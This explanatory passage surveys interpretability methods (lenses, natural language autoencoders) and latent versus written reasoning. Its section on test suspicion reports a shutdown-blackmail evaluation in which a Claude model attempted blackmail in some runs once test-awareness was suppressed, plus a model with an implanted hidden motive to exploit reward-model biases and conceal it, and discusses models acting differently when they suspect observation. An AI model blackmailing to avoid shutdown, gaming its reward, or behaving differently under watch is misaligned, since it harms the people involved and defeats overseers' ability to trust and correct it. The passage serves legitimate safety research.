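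Some content may fall outside the J-space because the lens has only one direction per token. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", for example, and "photosynthesis" as "phot". For words of more than one token, the researchers developed a *template lens*. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word, averaged the activations at the end of these passages, and contrasted this average with those for other words. This lens found concepts of up to four tokens about as well as single-token ones. But researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance, and it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

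Even a complete vocabulary wouldn't show how concepts fit together. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them, just as a list of "Ann", "Bo" and "helps" doesn't show who helps whom.

### Describing an activation in sentences

Sentences can express such connections, and a natural language autoencoder produces them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads this description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

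loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

Here h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction.

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense at first when given a middle-layer activation in place of a token, because it wasn't trained on such input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both copies a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Opus 4.5 sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses, and the verbaliser initially reproduces their assumptions about what activations contain.

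The verbaliser is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. A separate penalty discourages descriptions that drift too far from readable text. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to recover the true activations from the new descriptions.

The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, as with sparse autoencoders. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and their reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more useful for working out known facts about the text, though some gains were small. On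 one classification test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and test whether the edit changes the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times. The test had four steps:

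1. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description.
2. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations.
3. The researchers subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one, which gave a difference Δ.
4. They added a rescaled version of Δ to the model's real activation at the line break.

The last step uses this formula:

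h_new = h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|

With α at 0.5, the change is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

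The edited description contained the word "mouse", so Δ may just have encouraged the model to write about mice. A second experiment avoids this problem. Its system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer. However, the original preference for even numbers was fragile and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

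### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

A description that explains 70 percent of the variance in activations doesn't necessarily capture 70 percent of their meaning, because variance measures how much activations differ, whatever the differences represent. Suppose one part of an activation encodes the type of document and has a variance of 9, while another encodes whether the user is joking and has a variance of 1. A description that conveys the first part perfectly and omits the second would explain 90 percent of the variance. The J-space results show that this can matter in a real model, because a small share of the variance had most of the effect on what the model reported.

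The loss can be just as low when the description is false. For example, the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code in which "banana" stood for French legal documents. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the variance explained increased. The finished autoencoders showed little sign of such a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

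The descriptions are readable, but they often contain invented details. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives an example from the couplet, where the description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" although the prompt doesn't mention a jacket. Another description correctly identified the subject of a text as Korean historical records but named a source that the text didn't mention.

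General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstructions more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

Researchers can check the verbaliser's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they have no such check for its claims about what the original model had inferred or planned, which is usually what they want to learn. The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so when given an activation, it may produce a plausible conclusion that the original model never reached.

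### Signs that a model suspects a test

The most important use of these methods so far has been to look for suspicions that a model doesn't write down. In one safety test, a Claude model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

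To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a response as aware if any of the descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test. Anthropic reports awareness in 16 percent of runs in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and below 1 percent in real conversations on Claude.ai.

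These percentages depend on the number of tokens. If each description had an independent 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm, 22 percent of responses would count as aware by chance. The low rate in real conversations makes chance an unlikely explanation, unless test prompts cause more false alarms. Recognising the format of a familiar benchmark is also different from suspecting that someone is watching, and some descriptions named the benchmark.

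Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to resemble ordinary requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Results from the Jacobian lens also partly match the descriptions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues calculated a score from two words, "fictional" and "simulation". The score was higher at a position the autoencoder had flagged than at an unflagged one 85 percent of the time.

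Recognising a test can affect what a model does. In the blackmail test, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The model then called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. It still refused in the other 167, often on ethical grounds, so suspicion was only one reason it had behaved well.

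Anthropic has also tried natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted motive. The model exploits supposed biases in the system that scored it in training, and hides this from users. Without access to the training data, automated auditors found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 percent without it. The choice of layer mattered a lot, and explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer often included the model's individual biases but not the motive behind them.

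Both methods come from Anthropic, which tested them mainly on its own models, so the agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic has released code for both, along with trained autoencoders for several open models, so other researchers can repeat much of the work. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Chalnev independently developed a very similar verbaliser and reconstructor. Parts of the Jacobian lens results also have precedents. For example, Wendler and colleagues had already used the logit lens to find English words in the middle layers of models working in other languages.

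### Words and other formats

A model can hold the same information in two forms, only one of which shows up in the lens. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line as a position on a curve in its activations, and uses this to decide where to break the line. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a similar task. When the model only had to continue a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The swap also changed its answer from F to S when they asked for the first letter of the number.

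If Sonnet 4.5 also counts along a curve, it represents line length in two formats. The curve varies in fine steps and is enough for breaking lines. To answer questions, the model uses separate number words, which other parts of the network can also use.

Another experiment also found a difference between naming a property and using it. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose in the lens's list of words, but there was hardly any change in a probe for the programming language that read only the part of the activation outside the J-space. Real Python code did change the probe. Verb tense showed the opposite pattern, since a past-tense sentence strongly affected the probe for tense while the word "past" stayed far down the list.

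The J-space is organised around words, but it isn't purely discrete, and the rest of the activation isn't purely continuous. Each J-lens direction can be active to different degrees. The researchers also replaced a country's embedding with mixtures of two countries' embeddings, changing the proportions gradually. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions fairly evenly. From about a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The J-space part settled on one country in somewhat earlier layers, but the rest of the activation also came to switch sharply. Like the half-length tokens that Marro and colleagues tested, though, these mixtures never occur in ordinary text.

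Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that words are a convenient shared format because a language model can act only by producing tokens. A result already close to the vocabulary needs little translation before the model can report it or use it to choose its next word. If they are right, models that also generate images could develop a visual counterpart to the J-space.

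## Reasoning with vectors in place of words

In latent reasoning, a language model passes vectors instead of sampled tokens from one step of its reasoning to the next. If words are a convenient format only because the model has to produce tokens, it might reason better this way. Comparing latent reasoning with an ordinary chain of thought is a fairly direct way to find out what discrete tokens contribute.

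### Three designs

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a design called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After the question, a marker switches the model into latent mode. The model computes its final activation as usual, but the program doesn't turn it into a token. It uses the activation itself as the input at the next position:

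ordinary model: next input = embedding of the sampled token

Coconut: next input = final activation

In the toy network that completes "The capital of France is", the next input would be (2, 1) instead of the embedding of "Paris". A final vector of (2.2, 0.8), which could have produced the same word, would give a different input. After a fixed number of these vectors, called continuous thoughts, another marker switches the model back to words to write the answer. Each thought goes through all the layers, so it adds as much serial depth as a written token.

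The model learns this in stages, starting with ordinary written solutions. For a three-step problem, the next stage replaces step 1 with a thought, the stage after that replaces steps 1 and 2, and the last replaces all three, leaving only thoughts and the answer. Training scores only the remaining text, so it rewards thoughts that help the model predict that text, whether or not they resemble the missing steps.

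Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, stay closer to words. Their program calculates the probabilities of the next token, but instead of drawing one, it averages the embeddings e of the likeliest tokens, weighted by their probabilities p:

next input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

Suppose the embeddings of "Paris" and "Lyon" are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the program drops unlikely tokens such as "banana". "Paris" then has a probability of 88 percent and "Lyon" 12 percent, so the next input is their weighted average, (1.76, 0.24). The hope is that averaging the possible next words also averages their effects, but this would be exactly true only if the rest of the network were linear.

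Soft Thinking needs no training. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) suggests this is because the mixtures stay between embeddings the model was trained on. When Zhang and colleagues instead fed the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B its own final activations, as Coconut does but without Coconut's training, it solved none of the problems.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, put the extra steps inside the network. Their model has two opening layers, a block of four layers that can run any number of times, and two closing layers:

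e = Opening(tokens)

sᵢ = Block(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

probabilities = Closing(sᵣ)

The starting state s₀ is random, and the block receives e again in every round, which keeps the repetition stable. With 32 rounds, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, though the model stores weights for only eight. The number of rounds varied randomly during training, so users can choose it later. The model still produces ordinary tokens, so the rounds can replace a chain of thought or add to one.

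### Every reachable node in one vector

The main theoretical argument for continuous thoughts is that a vector can keep several options open when a sampled token has to choose one. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove this for a problem about graphs. (Their "superposition" means that one vector holds several candidate steps, not that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions.)

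Suppose a prompt lists the one-way links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→D, and asks whether a route from A leads to E or to F. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, each thought is the sum of the vectors for all the nodes reached so far, divided by the square root of their number:

| Thoughts so far | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |

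After two thoughts, the dot product is 0.45 with the vector for E and 0 with the vector for F, so the model answers E.

A two-layer transformer is enough for this. Its first layer gathers the start and end of each link at one position. In the second layer, the thought attends to every link whose start it already contains and adds the end of that link. When the thought contains only A, the matching links are A→B and A→C, so it adds B and C. The feed-forward block then removes faint traces of other nodes and gives the remaining nodes equal weight.

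After A, the model has to sample a token for either B or C. If it samples B, the next token is D, a dead end, so the model has to go back and try C. A written chain could also list B and C one after the other, but then it needs at least one token per node.

Zhu and colleagues prove that D thoughts are enough, where D is the graph's diameter, the number of links between the two connected nodes that are furthest apart. The best known result for written chains from a model with a fixed number of layers uses a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the number of nodes. For 100 nodes and a diameter of 10, that is 10 thoughts compared with roughly 10,000 tokens. But nobody has proved that a written chain needs on the order of n² steps, so the theorem doesn't show that vectors are faster than words.

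The proof also sets a maximum input length and assumes that all tokens have perpendicular embeddings, so the vectors must get wider as the vocabulary grows. In a narrower network, the vectors for different nodes would overlap and interfere with one another.

This problem also suits vectors unusually well, because each candidate is a single node. Candidates with several parts are harder to combine. Suppose one candidate solution is x = 1 with y = 2, and another is x = 3 with y = 4. Adding the vectors for these four facts gives the same total as adding those for x = 1 with y = 4, and x = 3 with y = 2. To keep the candidates apart, the model would have to bind the parts of each one together, as it does to distinguish "Ann helps Bo" from "Bo helps Ann", and that takes more space.

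Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA, a set of graph questions phrased in sentences such as "Every dax is a wug". The model was right almost always with continuous thoughts and about 75 percent of the time with written chains. A 12-layer version using written chains reached 83 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent. The continuous thoughts had larger dot products with reachable nodes than with unreachable ones, as the theory predicts. However, the written chains in the training data showed only the correct route, without any dead ends or backtracking. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on written chains that include the search.

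### Accuracy and cost

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on ProsQA and on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), with several variants of their method:

| Method | School mathematics | Graph questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
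| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Continuous thoughts clearly help in mathematics. They lead to more accurate answers than identical pause tokens do, so the vectors' contents matter as well as the extra computation. They are less accurate than a written chain of reasoning but use about 8 steps instead of 25 tokens. On the graph questions, almost all of the improvement comes from the training stages, because a model that goes through them does nearly as well without continuous thoughts.

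A later design, CODI, trains one model to reason in vectors alongside another that writes its steps, and makes their activations match at a key token. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), a CODI version of GPT-2 solved 42.2 percent of the mathematics problems in less than half as many steps as written chains, which solved 41.6 percent. But on ProsQA it scored only 81.6 percent, far below Coconut.

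Soft Thinking works with much larger models, but its gains are small. QwQ-32B's average on four mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 83.8 to 86.3 percent, and its correct solutions were 11.6 percent shorter. Two other models gained 1.7 and 1.1 points, and all three gained less than a point on programming tasks. These results use the settings that worked best, so they probably overstate the method's benefit.

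Some of the gain may also come from a stopping rule. The mixtures can make a model repeat itself endlessly, so the program ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for a set number of steps. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, QwQ-32B scored 83.3 percent with this rule and 73.3 percent without it. With an ordinary chain of thought, it scored 76.9 percent.

The looped model built by Geiping and colleagues has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens. Its score on a school mathematics test rose from zero with one round to between 35 and 42 percent with 32 rounds, depending on how strictly answers were marked. The model needed only about eight rounds on a common-sense test. It could write out its working on the mathematics test, so the rounds added to a chain of thought instead of replacing it.

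Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that runs the block only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, it solved about 2 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 10 percent for the looped version at the same stage. But the looped version did far more computation per token, and training it took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. The results therefore show that repetition helps this network, but not that it uses computation better than a larger network or a longer chain of thought would.

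The designs also differ in the time and memory they need. Coconut must compute its thoughts one after another during training, so n thoughts need n + 1 passes, whereas an ordinary model can learn from every position in a text at once. Repeating a block doesn't lengthen the text, but *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every round adds delay and that a standard key-value cache stores separate entries for each round. Geiping and colleagues reused a few cache entries without lowering their model's score on a conversation benchmark.

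According to *SuperThoughts* (2026), most earlier latent methods worked mainly in simple settings and often did worse than written chains on hard benchmarks. One exception is a set of models that Butt and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to use continuous inputs. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports that these models matched written chains on mathematics benchmarks.

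### When the model bypasses the vectors

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether Coconut models need their thoughts by removing them and asking for the answer immediately:

| Model | ProsQA with thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained on ordinary text | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, pretrained on ordinary text | 100% | 100% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
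| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The pretrained models had learned to answer in a single pass, so their thoughts contributed nothing. Models trained from scratch did rely on their thoughts. But without thoughts they scored below 50 percent, which is what guessing between two options would give, so some of the loss probably comes from testing them under conditions unlike anything in their training.

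The 12-layer model is about as large as GPT-2, so size alone doesn't explain why only the pretrained models took the shortcut. Width also matters. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two wide layers fell from 96 to 31 percent without its thoughts, while one with twelve narrow layers fell only from 72 to 70 percent. This fits Zhu and colleagues' assumption that a vector must be wide to hold many nodes.

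Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same shortcut by ending the latent reasoning early. Coconut and CODI rarely needed any latent thoughts to reach their usual answer on two sets of logic questions, one of which was ProsQA. On mathematics problems, they typically needed half to two-thirds of their latent thoughts.

Looped models can also fail to use their extra computation. In one failed training run, Geiping and colleagues found that the model had learned to ignore the state from the previous round, and it predicted text no better with 32 rounds than with one.

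In Soft Thinking, the model uses the vectors, but they affect it almost as ordinary tokens would. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced one mixture at a time with the embedding of its most probable token in QwQ-32B. The resulting activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals. This is partly because the mixtures were, on average, already close to a single token. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, roughly that of a choice between two words with probabilities of 96 and 4 percent. Where the probabilities were more even, the candidates were often prepositions or punctuation marks rather than different ways of solving the problem.

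They also gave another model, Pythia-1B, mixtures of random tokens in equal proportions. Its last layers still concentrated probability on a single next token, while an untrained copy kept it spread out. This tendency developed gradually during pretraining, which suggests that learning to predict single tokens causes a model to favor one. But the last layer produces the next-token prediction, so this concentration doesn't prove that the middle layers had merged the options.

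*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) also concludes that models rely mainly on the most probable token in a mixture. Adding randomness to the mixtures improved results on eight benchmarks, perhaps because it sometimes gave a less likely token the most weight, just as ordinary sampling sometimes picks a less likely token.

### One candidate or several

Hao and colleagues argued that Coconut searches several routes at once. They made the model switch back to words after one or two thoughts and recorded how probable it was to name each node. In one example, "lempus" was the most probable after one thought, at 0.33. A greedy search would have followed it, but after two thoughts, "rorpus", which is reached through a different node, had a probability of 0.87.

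This is weak evidence for a parallel search, since any language model assigns probabilities to several next words. A model that had already computed the answer could also spread its first prediction over several nodes and then predict the right route.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the unembedding table to the thoughts at every step. In the pretrained GPT-2, the final answer ranked highest from the beginning. In a model that wrote its steps, the next correct node ranked highest at first, and the answer did so only at the end. In the models trained from scratch, the next correct node ranked highest, but its wrong neighbours also received substantial probability. This result and the effect of removing the thoughts are good evidence that small networks can learn to hold several candidates. There is much less evidence that large pretrained models do so.

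Avoiding shortcuts may also make it harder to hold several hypotheses in one thought. *MUX* (2026) cites a study that found widespread shortcuts in one family of latent methods, and found that methods that reduced the shortcuts were worse at holding different hypotheses.

### Recovering a solution from the thoughts

Mathematics problems are a better test of whether people can read continuous thoughts, because the models use those thoughts to solve them. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus, and the model has to find the total time. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

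Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten highest-scoring tokens at each thought and searched backwards from the answer. To find a solution that combines 30 and 40 to get 70, they needed 30 and 40 at positions before 70, and the numbers that produce them either at earlier positions or in the question. When the model answered correctly, they found a complete known solution 93 percent of the time for Coconut and 71 percent for CODI. Solutions taken from other problems rarely matched, even when they tried five for each problem (7 percent for Coconut and 2 percent for CODI), so the high rates weren't simply due to the length of the lists.

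When the models answered wrongly, the search found a correct solution only 36 and 24 percent of the time. This is unsurprising, because a wrong answer usually comes from a different calculation. The method can't identify that calculation, because it only works when the solution is known in advance. Finding the numbers also doesn't show that the model computes with them.

The looped model is harder to interpret. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found no clear sign that its rounds either refine an answer gradually or follow steps like those in a written chain of thought. Translations of its states into words also became less meaningful as the number of rounds grew.

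### What discrete steps may contribute

Discrete steps may help correct errors. Suppose a count should stay at 5, but each step adds an error of 0.1. If a vector carries the count, it reaches 5.6 after six steps, which is closer to 6. If the model instead writes the count down after every step, it writes "5" each time, because 5.1 is closest to 5, and the error never builds up. Digital circuits remove noise from their signals in a similar way. However, a single large error, such as 0.6, makes the model write "6", which later steps may use as if it were correct. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which choosing one token makes precise calculation possible but risks an early mistake.

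No one seems to have tested this idea directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover 99 percent of Coconut's correct two-step solutions but only 38 percent of its five-step ones. This might mean that errors accumulate, but longer solutions also give the search more numbers to find, and only 13 of the correct answers had five steps. A direct test could add a little noise to each thought, with and without then rounding the thought to the nearest entry in a fixed list, and compare accuracy as problems get longer. Error correction may not require words. Geiping and colleagues designed their block to settle into the same state from different random starting points, and such a process can remove small errors while remaining continuous.

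Written steps also give training a target at every token. There is good evidence that this matters, because Coconut trained without written steps did no better than a model that only gave answers. Its final version reasons without words but needed written steps during training. Some latent methods don't need written solutions. The looped model learned from ordinary text without special demonstrations of reasoning, and Butt and colleagues used reinforcement learning. Both still depended on human-written text, at least for their basic training.

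Researchers have only partly tested whether people can read reasoning done in vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results suggest that they can, at least when a small model does short calculations that it first learned from written steps. But someone checking a model for mistakes or misbehaviour needs to recognise solutions that nobody expected, and a search for known solutions would miss these. A written chain at least puts them into words, even if it leaves out some of what influenced the answer.

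## What a chain of thought represents, to its reader and to the model

Written reasoning helps someone check a model only if the model uses the words in roughly the way the reader understands them. This can fail because a person reads the chain of thought as English, while the model computes its next tokens from it. The same tokens are the vehicles in both cases. English speakers fix a sentence's conventional content, but the sentence also has a role in the model's later steps. If use determines content, this role could give the sentence a second content, such as a number stored for a later step.

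### A check that only stores a number

Suppose a cinema has 14 rows of 12 seats, 31 seats are broken, and a model has to work out how many are usable. It writes:

1. 14 rows of 12 seats make 168 seats.
2. 31 are broken, and the question asks how many are usable.
3. Let me double-check the total: yes, 168.
4. 168 − 31 = 137.

A reader takes line 3 to mean that the model multiplied 14 by 12 again and got the same result. But suppose one attention head copied "168" from line 1, and another head retrieved it from line 3 when the model wrote line 4. Line 3 then only stores the number near where the model uses it. The total and the answer are both right, and the only false part is the suggestion that the model did a second calculation.

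A researcher could discover this by changing the text, but not by reading it. If she changes 168 to 158 in line 1 and lets the model write line 3, a real check should give 168 and a copy will give 158. If she makes the same change only in line 3 and the model answers 127, line 4 depends on line 3. She can also replace line 3 with "Total: 168". If the model answers 137 just as reliably, the words "let me double-check" did not affect its accuracy on this problem.

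Such words sometimes have an effect, as "Wait" did in the tests by von Recum and colleagues. The same phrase could start a real check in one chain and introduce a copied number in another.

### State over Tokens

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) give a general account of this difference in *State over Tokens*. They use "reasoning tokens" for what the model processes and "reasoning text" for the same tokens as an English reader interprets them. In their view, the tokens help produce the answer and sometimes read like a logical derivation, but they don't faithfully explain the computation. Levy and colleagues therefore describe the tokens as *state*, the information a process needs to continue.

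They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, her memory resets to what it was when she entered the room, and in each interval she can add only one word to the board. She might do several sums in her head and write down only the last result, and she might use abbreviations that an observer would misunderstand.

The comparison fits because a model could recompute its entire cache from the text, so only the text has to pass from one step to the next.

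A state can be useful even if it doesn't accurately explain how the model reached it, because different computations can lead to the same state. The model could get 168 by multiplying 14 by 12, adding 120 and 48, or recalling the product, and line 4 would be equally useful in each case.

In a shorter version of the paper, Levy and colleagues illustrate two mistakes that readers can make. Suppose the person at the whiteboard has to find the ninth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the previous two. She writes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34. One mistake is to think the board contains all the work. The numbers are essential to the process, but they don't show how she did each addition. The other mistake is to assume that the symbols mean what they seem to mean. She could write 11, 11, 12, 13, 15, 18, 23, 31, 44 instead, which would look wrong, and still get 34 by subtracting 10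 whenever she reads a number and adding 10 whenever she writes one.

The second example shows that a private code is possible, but not that language models use one. The first example is also unlike most chains of thought, because a list of Fibonacci numbers contains only results. A sentence such as "14 rows of 12 seats make 168" also names an operation. The model may have used a different operation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the 1, but the sentence gives researchers a specific claim to test.

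Levy and colleagues also contrast state, which guides later steps, with a log of past steps. The contrast is too sharp, because some states have to be accurate logs. For example, a model searching for a whole number that solves an equation might write "I have tried every value up to 5". This sentence is useful for choosing 6 as the next value because it correctly describes what the model has done. If the model had skipped 4, it might miss the solution.

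### Why the two readings often coincide

Training on human text favours the conventional use of words. In that text, "168 − 31 =" is usually followed by 137, so learning to predict the next token already trains a model to treat "168" as 168. A code that adds 10 to every number would need extra encoding and decoding steps, and would go against most of what the model has learned. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on natural language may bias models towards storing their state in words that match the computation.

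Several earlier results support this. In the tests by Lanham and colleagues, a model calculated with a number that had been altered in its chain of thought, and rewording the chain barely affected accuracy. Weaker models could also continue a stronger model's chain, which should not have been possible if the chain were a code private to the stronger model's weights. The models trained on unrelated maze traces are a different case, because they had no human prose to teach them what the steps conventionally mean.

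Most of this evidence concerns numbers and statements about the problem. There is less reason to expect the text to match the model's computation when a sentence describes the model's own activity. People who write "I double-checked this" have usually done the checking without writing it down. A model can therefore learn from their texts where to put the phrase, and that "yes" tends to follow it, without learning to check anything. Later training that rewards only the final answer would encourage real checks where they improve accuracy, but it wouldn't penalise a false claim to have checked if the claim didn't make the answer less accurate.

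Levy and colleagues want researchers to study the stored state directly. They ask how a model chooses what to write at each step, what information the text holds at different points, whether a model encodes that information the same way across problems, and how information travels through the sequence. Some experiments on iteration heads and on important sentences begin to answer these questions, though mostly for small models or short calculations.

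Levy and colleagues expect a conflict between making a text an efficient state and making it a faithful explanation, because the most useful state might be repetitive or unreadable, while a clear English account might leave out what the next step needs. A model could avoid some of this conflict by writing more, with some sentences for storage and others for explanation. But to describe its computation correctly, it would also need access to that computation, which a longer text doesn't provide.

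### The comparison with inner speech

People also store intermediate results in words when they talk silently to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) distinguishes three views of how this inner speech relates to thought: it may express thoughts that exist in another form, help people to think, or itself be a kind of thinking. Philosophers can combine these views.

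Peter Carruthers holds that when you silently say "the shop is closed", the sentence expresses your judgement but isn't the judgement itself. This fits Fodor's theory that people think in an innate mental language, because English sentences could then only report the results of that thinking.

Keith Frankish thinks some inner speech is part of thinking. Someone invited to a party with colleagues might ask herself, "What will it be like?" The question prompts her to remember earlier parties, which leads to "Henry will probably be there" and then to "I can't face that; I won't go". Each sentence gives automatic processes a smaller problem to solve, and without the sentences she might not have reached the decision.

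Wade Munroe's example is closer to the cinema trace. A person doing mental arithmetic repeats "six" to herself because she will need to carry it later. On an influential theory of working memory, only the sound of the word stays in memory, so she has to interpret it again as the number 6 before she can use it. Munroe concludes that the inner speech is essential to this reasoning, not just an aid. A model does something similar when it writes "168". The token re-enters the network at the first layer and has to be processed again before the model can subtract 31.

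Whether a chain of thought is thinking or a report of it may depend on the case. When DeepSeek-R1 goes through four options after a probe can already read its answer, the text looks more like the expression of a finished judgement. The text is much closer to Munroe's carried number when a model writes out a long series of steps that depend on one another.

Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, doubts that a language model on its own is a good model of a mind, because it lacks lasting memories, stable goals and a body. He proposes using it to supply inner speech to a larger system. The idea comes partly from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that talking aloud to themselves helps children with tasks such as tying shoelaces, and that this speech gradually becomes silent.

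One of Buckner's examples is Google's Inner Monologue robot, which has to move coloured blocks into bowls of a different colour. One component describes the scene in words, a language model writes a plan such as putting the yellow block in the blue bowl, and another component reports whether the action succeeded. These components and people all add to the same text. Developers trained the components separately, so the system works only if they all use "yellow" with its ordinary meaning. In an ordinary chain of thought, one network both writes and uses the text, so the words are less constrained to keep their conventional meanings.

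The analogy with human inner speech fails in other ways too. A person who stops talking to herself still has her memories and mental images, while a model's next step depends entirely on the text and its weights. Buckner also cites research in which people who reported little inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not noticeably worse at switching between tasks, so words seem to be one of several methods people can use. A model solving a long enough serial problem has to write intermediate results, unless its designers let it pass vectors between steps.

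Frankish thinks that silently saying "I will go to the gym today" can commit a person to going. A similar sentence in a chain of thought commits a model much less, because it affects the model only while the sentence, or later text based on it, remains in the input. Buckner points out that if you insult a chatbot and then delete the insult from the prompt, the model continues as though you had never sent it.

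A chain of thought wouldn't be trustworthy just because it closely matched inner speech. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1977 review that found people often give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their own decisions.

### Reading chains of thought for oversight

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer, though they think many researchers assume it is. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and about 24 percent presented the method as a way to make a system interpretable. Among papers on autonomous vehicles, 17 of 27 did. The researchers also classified 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 83.

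Under one definition, a chain of thought is faithful only if its reasoning is sound, its steps affect the answer, and it discloses all the relevant causes. A chain fails this test if, for example, it gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 without mentioning the change. Some computation outside the text must have corrected the error.

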